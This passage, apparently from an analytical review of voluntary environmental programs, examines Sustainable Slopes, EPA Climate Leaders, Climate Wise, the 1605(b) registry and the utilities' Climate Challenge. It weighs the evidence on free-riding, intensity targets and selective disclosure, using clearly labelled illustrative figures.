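The closest thing to a triggering disaster was the 1998 arson at Vail, which Hoover calls the watershed moment in the industry's environmental awakening. The fires brought national attention to the effects of ski resorts, but they were an attack on a resort rather than the result of an environmental failure in its operations. Sustainable Slopes therefore counts as a non-crisis program, although the arson makes it a less clear-cut case than 33/50.

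The charter also lacked the limits on expansion that the Forest Service was threatening to impose through its draft plan. It left decisions about when and where to build to be made project by project, so a resort could comply fully with the charter and keep expanding.

In 2002, after more than 14,000 public responses, the agency chose a different option. The Los Angeles Times' *In certain surveys on ski resorts, it's not easy being green* (2003) reports that, according to officials, the final plan cut the area allocated to downhill skiing from 93,000 acres to 51,500. That was still more than twice the 19,616 acres that people could ski there, though resorts typically use less than half of their allocated land.

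### Who joined and how they scored

Rivera and De Leon studied western ski areas during the program's first years. Resorts were more likely to join if they faced closer federal oversight and stronger pressure from state agencies, local environmental groups and public opinion. Similarly, companies that had recently been subject to enforcement actions were more likely to join the 33/50 program.

The study measured performance with a scorecard from the Ski Area Citizens' Coalition, an alliance of conservation groups that began grading western resorts in 2000. The coalition sent each resort two surveys and searched environmental impact statements, expansion proposals and other public records, sometimes through freedom of information requests. Several of the first edition's 11 criteria concerned building and expansion, such as whether a resort had cleared undisturbed forest for new runs or developed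 real estate alongside them. Recycling, water conservation, energy conservation and pollution reduction shared a single criterion.

Members tended to have lower grades than non-members. Rivera and De Leon attribute this to the program having no mechanism to prevent opportunism. Grist's *New Report Blasts Ski Industry’s Voluntary Environmental Program* quotes them as saying that members expected "to improve their 'green' reputation without actually implementing it". Rivera and De Leon also criticize the EPA and the Forest Service for lending the program credibility.

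*Is Greener Whiter Yet?* (2006), by the same two researchers and Charles Koerber, examined the program again after its first five years. It found no evidence that members did better than non-members overall, or in managing expansion, pollution, or wildlife and habitat. Members did score higher on conserving natural resources. These results are milder than those of the earlier study, which found that members did worse than non-members.

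The exception fits the researchers' account of what members did. In a passage Hoover quotes, they argue that resorts mostly chose measures that were easy and visible to customers, such as recycling, or that paid for themselves quickly, such as saving energy and water. Some resorts might have taken such measures without any program.

The 2006 study also reports how many members completed the annual self-assessment:

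| Year | Members that completed it | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 90 | 52% |
| 2005 | 54 | 30% |

Membership grew slightly while this number fell. The researchers conclude that a purely voluntary program is bound to suffer from free-riding if it has no performance standards, outside oversight, rewards or sanctions.

### Whether the grades show free-riding

The coalition's grades are an awkward measure of free-riding because they depend heavily on expansion. In one later edition, expansion over the previous five years determined 70 percent of a resort's grade (Duhigg, *Ski resorts barely make eco grade*), so a resort could do much of what the charter recommended and still fail.

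Northstar-at-Tahoe in California shows how far the two standards could diverge. A state recycling agency had given the resort awards for waste management six years in a row, and it was testing biodiesel in its buses. The coalition gave it an F, partly because the resort had opened 200 acres of new runs and planned to build more housing.

Jeff Berman, the coalition's chairman, justified its weighting by arguing that recycling does nothing to make up for the destruction of old-growth forest. If expansion does most of the environmental harm, the grades may reflect a resort's total impact better than the charter does, though they are a worse guide to whether the resort kept its pledge.

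The grades also reached back to decisions that resorts had made before they could join. Vail came last in the 2003–04 edition, mainly because of its Blue Sky Basin expansion of 1999–2000, according to High Country News' *Ski areas get greener*. A local official in Colorado complained that the coalition was "damning ski areas for their past sins". Copper Mountain and Breckenridge were both on the charter's list of endorsers, and both were among the five worst resorts in the coalition's first edition, which appeared within months of the launch. Membership can hardly have caused grades that rested on years of earlier development. (Two other endorsers, Aspen Highlands and 49 Degrees North, were among the top five.)

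This matters because poor performers can join a program without the program having caused their poor performance. Resorts that started well behind could join, improve more than resorts that didn't join, and still have lower grades.

A difference-in-differences estimate would account for that initial gap, but researchers can't make one from the coalition's grades because the coalition published none before the charter. They can try to correct for self-selection statistically, but this is especially difficult here because the pressures that led resorts to join were probably also linked to their grades. For example, a controversial expansion would attract environmental groups and federal scrutiny, making a resort more likely to join, and would also lower its grade.

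The members may still have been free-riding. A firm that joins to hide a poor record and then changes nothing is free-riding, even if the program didn't make it worse. King and Lenox warned of this kind of membership. The 2004 result is consistent with it, but also with heavily criticized resorts joining in good faith and needing years to improve.

Geraldine Link, the association's director of public policy, called the scorecard a "publicity stunt" and alleged that it gave As to resorts that answered the survey and failed some that were in court against coalition members. Berman confirmed the lawsuits but denied any favoritism, and he accused the association of discouraging resorts from answering. Link denied that the association told members what to do, but said she did "educate" them about the survey's bias.

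About half of the resorts answered the survey at the time of that dispute. For the others, the coalition had to rely on public records, which describe building projects in detail but probably contain less about efforts such as composting or staff training. If members were less willing to answer than non-members, their grades could have been too low for that reason alone. A resort that refused could still get a high grade later. Sierra-at-Tahoe declined to cooperate with the 2003–04 edition because it considered the coalition biased, and it received an A in the next one, according to SAM Magazine's *SACC Releases Environmental Grades* (2004).

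The coalition also graded only a small number of resorts, 70 in late 2002 and 76 a year later. If 50 of the 76 were members and scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' averages would be about 9.5 points either way. The membership count and standard deviation are invented, but they illustrate why the 2006 finding of no overall difference doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Having five years of grades helps less than it might seem to, because a single large expansion could lower a resort's grade in all five.

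Later grades suggest no relationship between membership and a resort's grade. Hoover reports that 74 of the 82 resorts the coalition evaluated in 2012 (90 percent) were members. In the 2012–13 rankings, nine of the ten best resorts and nine of the ten worst were members, as one would expect if membership were unrelated to grades. But by then only eight graded resorts were outside the program, too few for a useful comparison.

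The self-assessment figures are better evidence of free-riding, because they don't depend on the coalition or on anyone's view of expansion. Filling in the self-assessment form was one of the few definite things the association asked of members each year, and by 2005 seven in ten did not do it. A resort that skipped the form may still have saved energy or protected a wetland, but it stayed on the list of endorsers without giving the association even its own account of what it had done.

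### The industry's reply

At the launch, Link had argued that regulation only helps to avoid the worst, while a voluntary program could bring out the best. When the 2004 study appeared, according to High Country News, she did not answer its main criticisms but pointed to progress on climate change. At least 71 resorts had publicly supported a bill in Congress to limit greenhouse gases, and many were buying renewable energy.

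She objected more directly to the scorecard, telling Duhigg that resorts were businesses and could not pledge never to grow. She also argued that customers wanted the things that earned bad grades, such as new terrain, snowmaking and lodging on the mountain.

Others in the industry defended the program as a start. Luke Cartin, Vail's environmental coordinator, said in SAM Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Sustainable Slopes* that few industries had anything like it and that small resorts could take part as well as large ones. Some observers thought it unfair to expect a trade association to police its own members. Even Rocky Smith of Colorado Wild, the group behind the scorecard, accepted that the association couldn't do any "heavy-duty enforcement".

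But some insiders agreed with the critics. Auden Schendler, who ran environmental affairs at Aspen Skiing Company, had supported the program early on but came to think it had failed to evolve. His own company had adopted the ISO 14001 standard, which requires outside audits. In 2005 the association was considering several levels of membership, and a resort might have reached gold by having a third party certify its environmental plan. Schendler hoped the embarrassment of sitting at a lower level would serve as an informal penalty.

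After its five-year review, the association published a revised charter with updated practices and new options for resorts, but the charter remained "completely voluntary", according to SGB's *NSAA Revises Environmental Charter*. Years later Hoover still described it as a list of great suggestions. The association did add a separate climate program in which each resort set an emissions target and committed to at least one measurable step a year. Eighteen resorts had signed up for its second year, while more than 190 had endorsed the charter. In an industry survey from the same period, 80 percent of responding resorts were "very interested" in addressing climate issues, but only 10 percent had completed a greenhouse gas inventory.

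### The 2020 revision

The association made a larger change in 2020, when it began letting members earn badges in up to ten areas, such as climate change action, energy and transportation (Foster, 2021, *Case Study on Developing a Comprehensive Voluntary Environmental Performance and Process Standard*). To earn a badge, a resort sends the association documents showing that it has met certain indicators, which it can do every two years.

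The badges address one of the program's original weaknesses. In 2000, a resort that did nothing got the same recognition as one that did a great deal, but a resort must submit evidence to earn a badge. The National Ski Areas Association reviews that evidence itself, so the check still comes from inside the industry. The badges are also optional, so a resort can endorse the program, earn none and remain a member. On its *Sustainable Slopes* page, the association invites resorts to endorse the program and join more than 200 of their peers "as a leader in sustainability".

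Foster calls the revision a major improvement but thinks it doesn't go far enough. He designed a rival standard for the Wyoming resort Jackson Hole, so he is not a neutral judge. His standard would make every criterion compulsory within five years. His paper does not measure whether resorts with badges improved more than those without, and the association's page gives no figures on environmental results.

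## The EPA's Climate Leaders program

In February 2002 the EPA launched Climate Leaders, in which companies measured their greenhouse gas emissions, set a goal for reducing them and reported their progress each year. Unlike the ski industry's program, it asked every member for a numerical goal and had agency staff to review the figures. But each company chose its own goal, and some took years to do so.

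No accident prompted the launch of Climate Leaders. President George W. Bush announced it as part of a plan to slow the growth of US emissions. His administration promoted voluntary programs as an alternative to mandatory cuts, so the threat of regulation was weaker than it had been for 33/50. The program began with 35 members, according to EPA's *Basic Information*, and more than 180 companies had joined by the end of 2008.

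### What members had to do

Members agreed to complete four steps, according to *Climate Change* (2006), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. A company had to count the emissions from its whole business, write a plan for collecting the data reliably, agree on a reduction goal with the EPA and report every year. The EPA expected companies to finish the count within about a year of joining and set the goal within about two. In return, it offered public recognition and up to 80 hours of free technical help. It also visited at least one site per company to check the figures, unless the company hired an outside verifier.

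A goal had to cover at least all of a company's US operations, run for five to ten years and be "aggressive" compared with the EPA's projections for the industry. It also had to be measured from the most recent year with data, so that companies couldn't claim credit for old cuts, as they could under 33/50.

Within these limits, companies could choose very different goals:

| Company | Goal | Period |
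|---|---|---|
| General Electric | 1% less in total, worldwide | 2004–12 |
| American Electric Power | 4% less in total, US | 2001–06 |
| 3M | 30% less in total, US | 2002–07 |
| Miller Brewing | 18% less per barrel, US | 2001–06 |
| Pfizer | 35% less per dollar of revenue, worldwide | 2000–07 |

The percentages are hard to compare. General Electric's goal, which looks the weakest, would have required a 22 percent cut in emissions per unit of output if the company's output had grown by 3 percent a year.

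### The 2006 audit

By November 2005, 38 of the program's 74 members had set a goal. Members were supposed to do this within two years, but 13 of the other 36 had joined in 2002, about three or more years earlier. Another five had joined in 2003. The remaining 18 had joined in 2004 or 2005 and were still within the two years.

The EPA caused some of the delay by not finishing its reporting guidelines until April 2004. Companies also struggled to count emissions from complicated businesses, and one was waiting for the outcome of a lawsuit that would affect its emissions. About a third of the companies that joined in the first two years still had no goal.

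GAO found that the EPA had no written policy for dealing with members that fell behind. Officials said they could telephone a company, send it a letter or remove it from the program, but they had never removed anyone for lack of progress. They thought it was better for the environment to keep working with companies that were making a good-faith effort. A company could therefore free-ride by calling itself a Climate Leader for years without promising any reduction. The audit does not establish how many of the slow members were free-riding.

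GAO recommended that the EPA write down the consequences of missing a step. In its reply, the EPA did not address the recommendation, but pointed out that the program had grown to 85 companies and that five had met their goals.

### How a company can meet its goal while its emissions rise

Half of the 38 goals were for total emissions. Another 18 were intensity targets, meaning goals stated per unit of output or revenue, and one company had a goal of each type. A company can meet an intensity target while its total emissions rise, because

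total emissions = emissions per dollar of revenue × revenue.

Pfizer's goal was to cut emissions per dollar of revenue by 35 percent between 2000 and 2007. The table uses invented figures for revenue growth to show how its total emissions would have changed if it had exactly met that goal.

| Revenue growth over the seven years | Change in total emissions |
|---|---|
| None | −35% |
| 30% | −15.5% |
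| 54% | 0 |
| 100% | +30% |

Emissions would have risen if revenue had grown by more than 54 percent (1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54), or a little over 6 percent a year. Higher prices also count as progress toward a per-dollar target. If Pfizer had sold the same quantity of medicine but raised its prices by 2.5 percent a year, its emissions per dollar would have fallen by 16 percent with no change in its emissions. Only four companies measured intensity in financial terms. The other 15 used physical units such as tons of cement, which avoids this problem but still allows emissions to rise as production grows.

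The president's national goal was also an intensity target, an 18 percent cut in emissions per dollar of economic output between 2002 and 2012. The administration itself projected that total emissions would rise by 13 percent over that period. Government forecasters had expected intensity to fall by 14 percent without any new policy. By 2006 they had raised that forecast to 17 percent, largely because energy prices had risen, so the country was on course to meet nearly all of the goal anyway.

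A company with an intensity target can still reduce its total emissions. The EPA projected that four of the five companies due to reach their goals in 2005 would do so, although only one of them had promised to.

### Climate VISION and its conditions

In 2003 the Department of Energy and other agencies started a companion program, Climate VISION, for trade associations. By November 2005, 14 of its 15 participating groups had numerical goals. The department generally did not negotiate the terms, and a group could use a goal it had already adopted elsewhere.

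Nine of the 14 said that meeting their goals would depend on what the government did for them. The American Chemistry Council wrote that without incentives and the removal of barriers, it would be "difficult, if not impossible" for its industry to do its share. The National Lime Association asked for tax changes, help with permits and assurance that its members would not lose market share to foreign producers. Car manufacturers said their success would depend partly on policies that "avoid mandates".

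Firms often join voluntary programs to avoid stricter rules, but some of these groups were also asking for looser ones. Such requests could have good environmental reasons, such as when permit rules held up a more efficient plant. But making their goals conditional on these requests also gave the groups an excuse if they fell short. The Department of Energy told GAO that the participating agencies had taken on no obligations in connection with the groups' letters. Like the EPA, it had no written policy for participants that fell behind.

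### No comparison with non-members

In 2005 the EPA estimated that Climate Leaders members were reducing emissions by the equivalent of 8 million metric tons of carbon a year, less than half of 1 percent of the US total. It added up the average yearly cuts it expected from the first 35 companies with goals. EPA's *Benefits of Partnership* later put the reduction at more than 11 million tons, assuming members would achieve their goals. Neither figure excludes cuts that members would have made without the program, so neither is an estimate of the program's effect.

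Even a company that far exceeded its goal may have done so for reasons other than the program. Exelon, an electricity company, pledged to cut its emissions by 8 percent between 2001 and 2008, and EPA's *Partner News* announced in 2009 that the company had cut them by more than 35 percent. Exelon may have made an exceptional effort, or it may have chosen a goal well below what it already expected to achieve.

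Overlap with other programs makes the effect of Climate Leaders harder to isolate. GAO found that 60 of the 74 members also took part in at least one other EPA program, and IBM took part in 11 others. If a company saved electricity with help from Energy Star, the EPA's energy efficiency program, both programs could count the same reduction. A simple comparison between members and non-members would also attribute any reductions from the other programs to Climate Leaders.

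No study appears to have compared members' emissions with those of a control group. The case therefore shows weak design and slow progress, but it does not show that the program failed to cut emissions. One obstacle to a controlled comparison was that, for most of the program's life, the United States had no compulsory register of greenhouse gases comparable to the TRI. Researchers could at least have attempted a comparison for power plants, because an EPA database covered their emissions. GAO used it to calculate that members' plants produced nearly 18 percent of the carbon dioxide from US electricity generation in 2000.

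### What investors expected

In *Voluntary Corporate Environmental Initiatives and Shareholder Wealth*, Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn (2011) measured how share prices changed when companies announced that they were joining Climate Leaders or had set a goal. For the days around each announcement, they estimated the share's abnormal return, which is its actual return minus the return expected from how it usually moves with the stock market. For example, if a share usually rises by 1.2 percent when the market rises by 1 percent, but after the announcement rises by only 0.2 percent for the same market rise, its abnormal return is −1 percent.

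The sample excludes announcements that coincided with other important company news. For comparison, it includes companies that endorsed the principles of Ceres, a network of environmental and public interest groups that asks for general commitments but not emissions targets. The table covers the three trading days centered on each announcement and leaves out the fall of 2008, when the financial crisis made markets extremely volatile.

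| Announcement | Number | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Joining Climate Leaders | 58 | −1.00% |
| Setting a Climate Leaders goal | 16 | −1.13% |
| Endorsing the Ceres principles | 19 | +0.45% (not significant) |

Including fall 2008 shrinks the average abnormal return for all three types of announcement together from −0.73 percent to −0.20 percent, which is no longer statistically significant. The excluded announcements must therefore have had an average abnormal return of almost +3 percent. Leaving out a financial crisis is reasonable, but the finding is less secure than it appears in the table.

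If the price falls were real, they count against the view that members were simply free-riding. A company that expects to gain a good reputation at almost no cost should become slightly more valuable. Investors seem to have expected membership to cost more than it would bring in, presumably because they thought members would spend money on reducing emissions.

However, share prices reflect what investors expected on the day, and a company could still have done little afterwards. The losses averaged $3 billion per company that joined, which seems large for a promise to count emissions and negotiate a goal, although a few very large companies can skew such an average. Investors may have seen the announcement as a sign of other problems, such as a shortage of profitable projects or managers who paid too little attention to profit.

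Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn found some evidence that managers' own interests played a part. Companies were more likely to join if their rules gave shareholders little power over management, and these companies' shares fell further when they joined. Their managers could enjoy the public recognition while shareholders bore the loss. Companies that had faced more shareholder resolutions on climate change were also more likely to join, so some may have been giving in to activists. Either way, a company could join and make real emissions cuts against its investors' wishes.

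Membership might still have benefited companies later by preparing them for regulation. One test came in June 2009, when the House of Representatives narrowly passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. Over the next two trading days, 41 Climate Leaders members that had set or achieved goals had an average abnormal return of 0.4 percent, which was not statistically significant. The average for 31 members of the Chicago Climate Exchange was 0.9 percent, or 0.8 percent after a detailed adjustment for industry, though the adjusted figure was significant only at the 10 percent level.

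The Exchange was a private market for emissions permits whose members made legally binding commitments and had their emissions independently verified. Joining it had not significantly affected companies' share prices. Investors may have thought that experience trading permits would be more useful under the bill than a goal a company had set for itself. But the samples are small, and finding a significant effect for one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differed.

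### Why the EPA ended it

On September 15, 2010, the EPA told members that it would phase out its services over the coming year. It gave two main reasons in its letter (EPA, 2010): state and private climate programs had become strong enough to take over, and the agency was introducing mandatory greenhouse gas reporting. The first such rule had taken effect that January, according to FMLink's *EPA to transition Climate Leaders to state or private sector programs* (2010). The rule did not require companies to set reduction goals, so the EPA encouraged members to pursue those through other programs.

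The letter praised members' "impressive efforts" but did not say how much they had cut emissions or suggest that the program had failed. *Lessons Learned from EPA's Climate Leaders Program* (Futran, 2011) draws on interviews with only 13 people, four from the EPA and nine from member companies, mostly large ones with their own environmental staff. Some interviewees attributed the decision to the Obama administration's wish to look tougher on the environment than its predecessor. Several were angry that the news had come about a month before the program's annual meeting, and some said they kept their plane tickets so that they could "yell at EPA in person".

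The EPA also wrote that Climate Leaders had helped inform the mandatory reporting rules. If so, the program had a benefit that a comparison of members' and non-members' emissions would not show, because the rules applied to companies whether or not they had joined.

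## Climate Wise, the federal emissions registry and the utilities' Climate Challenge

Three federal climate programs of the 1990s had controlled evaluations, which Climate Leaders seems never to have had. Climate Wise recruited manufacturers, Climate Challenge recruited electric utilities, and a federal registry let any organization report what it had done about its greenhouse gas emissions. All three belonged to the Climate Change Action Plan that President Clinton announced in 1993, the year his proposed energy tax failed in Congress. No accident prompted any of them, so they count as non-crisis programs.

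### What Climate Wise and the registry asked for

The EPA set up Climate Wise in 1993 for industrial companies other than electric utilities. A member estimated its emissions in a base year, either the year it joined or any earlier year back to 1990. It then chose actions to reduce emissions, set a goal for 2000 and sent the EPA progress reports. The EPA supplied a checklist of measures, such as improving boilers and steam traps, and offered free telephone advice from energy experts. It also held an annual event to honor outstanding members. At its peak the program had more than 600 members with several thousand facilities. The EPA moved it into Energy Star around the end of the decade.

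The registry is usually called 1605(b), after the section of the Energy Policy Act of 1992 that created it. It involved no pledge, so it is a borderline case of a voluntary environmental program, but most of the organizations that used it had made pledges under other programs. The Energy Information Administration, the federal agency that ran the registry, counted 222 reporting organizations for 2000. They listed 1,882 projects and claimed direct reductions equivalent to 187 million metric tons of carbon dioxide.

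### Energy bills as a stand-in for emissions

Morgenstern and colleagues wanted to compare members of both programs with similar factories that had not joined. There was no compulsory register of greenhouse gas emissions, so they used confidential Census Bureau records of each manufacturing plant's spending on fuel and electricity, the value of its shipments, its location and its industry.

Much of a factory's carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel, and the power stations that supply its electricity also emit carbon dioxide. If prices and the type of fuel stay the same, a plant that burns 10 percent less coal cuts both its spending on coal and the resulting emissions by 10 percent, so spending is as good a measure as emissions.

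Energy bills are a worse measure of emissions when a plant changes fuels. Gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal for the same heat but has often cost more, so a plant that switches may cut its emissions while its fuel bill rises. Energy bills also miss greenhouse gases that don't come from energy use, such as the carbon dioxide that cement kilns drive out of limestone. They would therefore miss the substantial cuts that some chemical companies in Climate Wise reportedly made in nitrous oxide, a by-product of making adipic acid. The census records also don't separate price from quantity, so a plant that negotiated a cheaper electricity contract would appear to have saved energy.

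### What the matched comparison found

The researchers could link 377 of Climate Wise's 671 members and 83 of the registry's 383 reporters to the census records. Many of these were whole companies, so the samples contained 2,311 and 1,791 plants, respectively. The registry sample leaves out electric power companies, which made up more than a third of reporters. Because every plant of a member company counted as a member, plants that did nothing may have diluted the estimated effect, as in some studies of 33/50.

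The researchers then used propensity scores to match each member plant, in the year it joined, with a non-member. They compared how each plant's energy spending changed over the next one, two and three years.

| Program | Fuel spending | Electricity spending |
|---|---|---|
| Climate Wise | No clear effect | 3–5% higher, but not after two years |
| 1605(b) registry | No clear effect | 4–8% lower for at least three years |

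The 10 percent upper limit on both programs' effects is based on many versions of this comparison, and the effects were probably below 5 percent. Varying the statistical model and the time span produced 72 median estimates. Only four were larger than 5 percent, and seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about four significant results in 72 independent tests, so the electricity results in the table are weak evidence of a real change in either direction.

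The increase under Climate Wise is odd for a program that promoted energy efficiency. Some members may have replaced fuel with electricity, which lowers emissions at the factory but raises them at the power station. Fast-growing plants were also more likely to join, and matching may not have fully corrected for their growth. If so, the true effects of both programs would be somewhat better than estimated.

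The evidence for a decrease among registry reporters looks stronger, as Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2008) say in *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs*. But other programs, such as Energy Star, may have caused part of the decrease. The registry's form had no question about which other programs companies had joined, so the researchers could not separate the effects.

The researchers also distrusted their correction for hidden differences, because its estimates of Climate Wise's effect on electricity spending ranged from a 76 percent cut to an 82 percent increase, depending on the year plants joined. The 10 percent limit therefore relies on the matching.

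A small effect is also plausible because companies pay for energy, so they already had an incentive to use less of it, and many had been looking for savings for years. Toxic waste had no such price, and industry had largely ignored some of it until the 1980s. An invitation from the EPA could therefore draw companies' attention to cheap cuts in toxic releases more easily than to cheap cuts in energy use.

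### How a firm can report reductions while its emissions rise

The reductions reported to the registry were much larger than any the matched comparison could detect, partly because the registry's rules were flexible. An organization could report on its whole business or only on chosen projects. It could compare its emissions with those of a past year or with a hypothetical case in which it had done nothing. It could report either total emissions or emissions per unit of output.

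Suppose a utility made four changes between 1990 and 2000. The figures are invented.

| | Million tons of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|
| Emissions in 1990 | 10.0 |
| Running coal plants for longer to meet demand | +2.0 |
| Closing a nuclear unit and using coal instead | +0.5 |
| Making one coal plant more efficient | −0.4 |
| Converting another coal unit to gas | −0.6 |
| Emissions in 2000 | 11.5 |

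The utility's emissions have risen by 15 percent. To show a reduction, it reports by project, listing the efficiency work and the gas conversion but not the other two changes. For each project, it then compares the unit's emissions with what they would have been without the project, which gives savings of 0.4 and 0.6 million tons. The registry records a reduction of 1 million tons, and every figure in the report may be accurate.

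The utility could also report a reduction for its whole business by measuring emissions per megawatt-hour. If it generated 12 million megawatt-hours in 1990 and 15 million in 2000, that rate fell from 0.83 to 0.77 tons, or by 8 percent.

The reported million tons can't be taken as the program's effect either, because federal limits on the pollution that causes acid rain may have prompted the conversion to gas.

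Selective disclosure means publishing the favorable part of a record and leaving out the rest. Kim and Lyon (2011) tested for this in *Strategic environmental disclosure* by comparing the reductions firms reported to the registry with their actual emissions. They found that participants could report reductions while their emissions rose, and that non-participants reduced their emissions more.

This doesn't show that reporting made firms pollute more. The registry may have attracted growing companies that had more to explain. In an earlier paper on electric utilities, which Morgenstern and colleagues summarize, the same two economists found that participants tended to be larger and to have faster-growing emissions, but that participation had no measurable effect on their emissions per unit of output. The registry's figures are still a poor guide to which companies were reducing their emissions.

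The Department of Energy tightened the registry's rules in 2006. *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025) states that President George W. Bush had wanted a system rigorous enough for companies to earn credits they could use under a future emissions cap. In 2025 the department proposed to rescind the requirements for reporting, certification and independent verification. Lewis supported the proposal on behalf of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group.

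### The utilities' Climate Challenge

Electric utilities had a stronger political reason than most companies to volunteer. They were among the country's largest emitters, and the Clinton administration was considering a system of tradable emissions permits. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) describes Climate Challenge as an attempt to make such rules unnecessary. The trade association for investor-owned utilities, the Edison Electric Institute, helped create the program. Its president said the industry would keep up voluntary work while "opposing government and international mandates". The Department of Energy itself told utilities that an effective voluntary effort might remove the need for legislation and that their emissions cuts might earn credit against future requirements.

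The threat's credibility is open to dispute. Heo, Krutilla and Good (2009) argue in *Can Voluntary Environmental Program Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* that after the energy tax failed, binding limits on carbon dioxide were unlikely in the near term.

The trade groups signed a general agreement with the department in April 1994, and individual utilities began signing their own the following year. By 2000 there were 124 agreements, and the signatories accounted for about 60 percent of utilities' 1990 carbon emissions. A utility could choose among six kinds of pledge. It could promise to cut its emissions below their 1990 level, but it could also set an intensity target, finance a specific project or contribute to an industry initiative, so joining didn't require it to limit its own emissions. Members reported every year and the department reviewed the reports, but it didn't penalize members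 that missed their commitments, and a utility could leave at any time.

The program aimed to return the industry's emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. Instead, they rose by 20 percent between 1990 and 1999, according to the environmental group NRDC. The program clearly missed its goal, but the rise in emissions does not measure the program's effect.

*Voluntary behavior by electric utilities* (Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider, 2000) was the first study to compare members with non-members. It covered large utilities east of the Rocky Mountains from 1995 to 1997 and found no sign that joining reduced carbon dioxide emissions. Utilities predicted to promise larger cuts actually cut less. Welch and colleagues suspected that the program lacked even the implicit threat of regulation that had supported 33/50. But their sample was small (41 utilities, by Heo and colleagues' count) and covered only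 the program's early years, when many investments would not yet have had time to show results.

### Early and late joiners

Delmas and Montes-Sancho followed 132 investor-owned utilities through 2000 and asked whether it mattered when a utility joined Climate Challenge. They defined early joiners as those that signed at a March 1995 ceremony attended by Vice President Al Gore. These utilities had spent more than a year negotiating the program's terms. Late joiners signed between the end of 1995 and 1998, after the terms were fixed.

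Early joiners reduced their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity significantly more than non-members did. Late joiners did not, and members as a whole did not differ significantly from non-members. Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the early joiners' behavior "substantive" cooperation and the late joiners' "symbolic", a form of free-riding in which a firm takes part without improving its performance.

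They explain the difference by the pressures on each group. Early joiners tended to:

- operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws more often;
- spend more on dealings with regulators;
- belong to the trade association;
- rank among the biggest electricity sellers in their state.

Regulators and campaigners were more likely to check what early joiners did. Early joiners had also invested more in pollution control before the program began. They could gain by recording those efforts, in case the government later gave credit for them, and by persuading competitors to bear similar costs.

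Late joiners had more reason to join than to cut emissions. By then, staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Joining removed that criticism and committed a utility to little, since the program had no penalties. Late joiners also had more work to do because they had invested less beforehand. They may have thought that nobody would miss their contribution. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that members had already promised cuts equal to 45 percent of what the United States had pledged internationally.

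This account is plausible, but the lack of a significant effect among late joiners is weak evidence that they did nothing, because there were so few of them. An earlier working paper by Delmas and Montes-Sancho, with a slightly different sample and measure, contains only 21 late joiners, compared with 61 early joiners and 51 non-members.

The size of the early joiners' effect is also hard to believe. The working paper estimates that a typical utility that joined early would have reduced its emissions from 0.67 tons per megawatt-hour in 1995 to 0.418 tons in 2000. That is a cut of 38 percent, or about 7.5 percent a year. The corresponding figure for all members is 2.5 percent a year. If both were right, a simple weighted average implies that late joiners' emission rates rose by about 12 percent a year:

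(82 × 2.5 − 61 × 7.5) ÷ 21 = −12.

The two figures come from separate models, so they need not fit together exactly, but a gap this large suggests that at least one is far off.

Self-selection is a further problem, because utilities that had already invested in cleaner operations might have kept improving without Climate Challenge. Delmas and Montes-Sancho tried to correct for this by predicting when each utility would join, partly from the politics of its state. But states with greener politicians may also have pushed utilities to reduce emissions in other ways, and the corrected estimate would wrongly attribute those cuts to the program. The evidence that early and late joiners were different kinds of company is stronger than the evidence that the program made early joiners cleaner.

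### Following power plants after the program ended

Heo and colleagues studied 358 power plants from 1990 to 2006, 225 of which belonged to members. They used a fixed-effects model, which compares each plant with itself over time and so controls for fixed differences between plants.

While the program was running, member plants emitted 44 pounds less carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour than expected. That is about 2 percent of the 2,106-pound average for all plants, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a cut of about 5 percent to an increase of about half a percent. This estimate is precise enough to be evidence against a large average effect, unlike most of the null results on 33/50.

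From 2001 to 2006, the estimated cut was about 3 percent and barely statistically significant. Members had shifted toward fuels that emit less carbon dioxide, and such investments can take years to reduce emissions. But the model has no year effects, so the estimate may include changes that were happening across the industry. Heo and colleagues mention growing public concern about global warming as another possible cause.

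They also conclude that membership raised plants' total emissions, both during the program and afterwards. Their coefficients don't support this. In their model the effect depends on a plant's size, and during the program it equals

0.166 − 0.013 × the natural logarithm of the plant's yearly output in megawatt-hours.

The first number, 0.166, applies to a plant that generates one megawatt-hour a year, so it does not by itself show a rise at member plants. The logarithm of generation averages 13.76 for member plants, which gives 0.166 − 0.179 = −0.013, or a cut of about 1 percent. The same calculation for the years after the program gives almost exactly zero.

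### A ceiling for eleven other programs

The EPA ran many other voluntary climate programs that no one had compared with a control group. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reduction Programs Have Limited Potential* (2008) reviewed eleven of them. Most dealt with methane or industrial gases that warm the climate far more per ton than carbon dioxide. The Inspector General, the agency's independent watchdog, concluded that the programs were unlikely to cut more than 19 percent of their sectors' projected 2010 emissions.

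This figure is a projection based on the EPA's estimates of how much each sector could cut at a given cost per ton. The Inspector General assumed that companies would volunteer only for measures with no net cost, such as capturing methane from a coal mine when selling the gas covers the expense. The table shows five of the nine sectors for which the EPA had estimates.

| Source of emissions | Projected for 2010 (million tons) | Possible cut at no net cost | Possible cut at up to $15 a ton |
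|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas systems | 138.6 | 15% | 19% |
| Landfills | 125.4 | 10% | 42% |
| Coal mines | 51.1 | 49% | 86% |
| Semiconductor factories | 28.2 | 57% | 71% |
| Refrigerant production | 26.3 | 0% | 95% |
| All nine sectors | 447.8 | 19% | 43% |

The free cuts in all nine sectors add up to 86 million tons, which is 19 percent of 447.8 million. The programs would reach that total only if every company took every free measure, and the Inspector General found several obstacles, including companies' reluctance to share data or to work with a regulator. The programs could exceed it if some companies were willing to pay for cuts, as the three refrigerant producers may have been. They reported cuts of almost 23 million tons in 2005, although the EPA's estimates show no free cuts for their sector in 2010. Other possible explanations are that the producers had already used up the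 free measures or that the reported cuts are unreliable.

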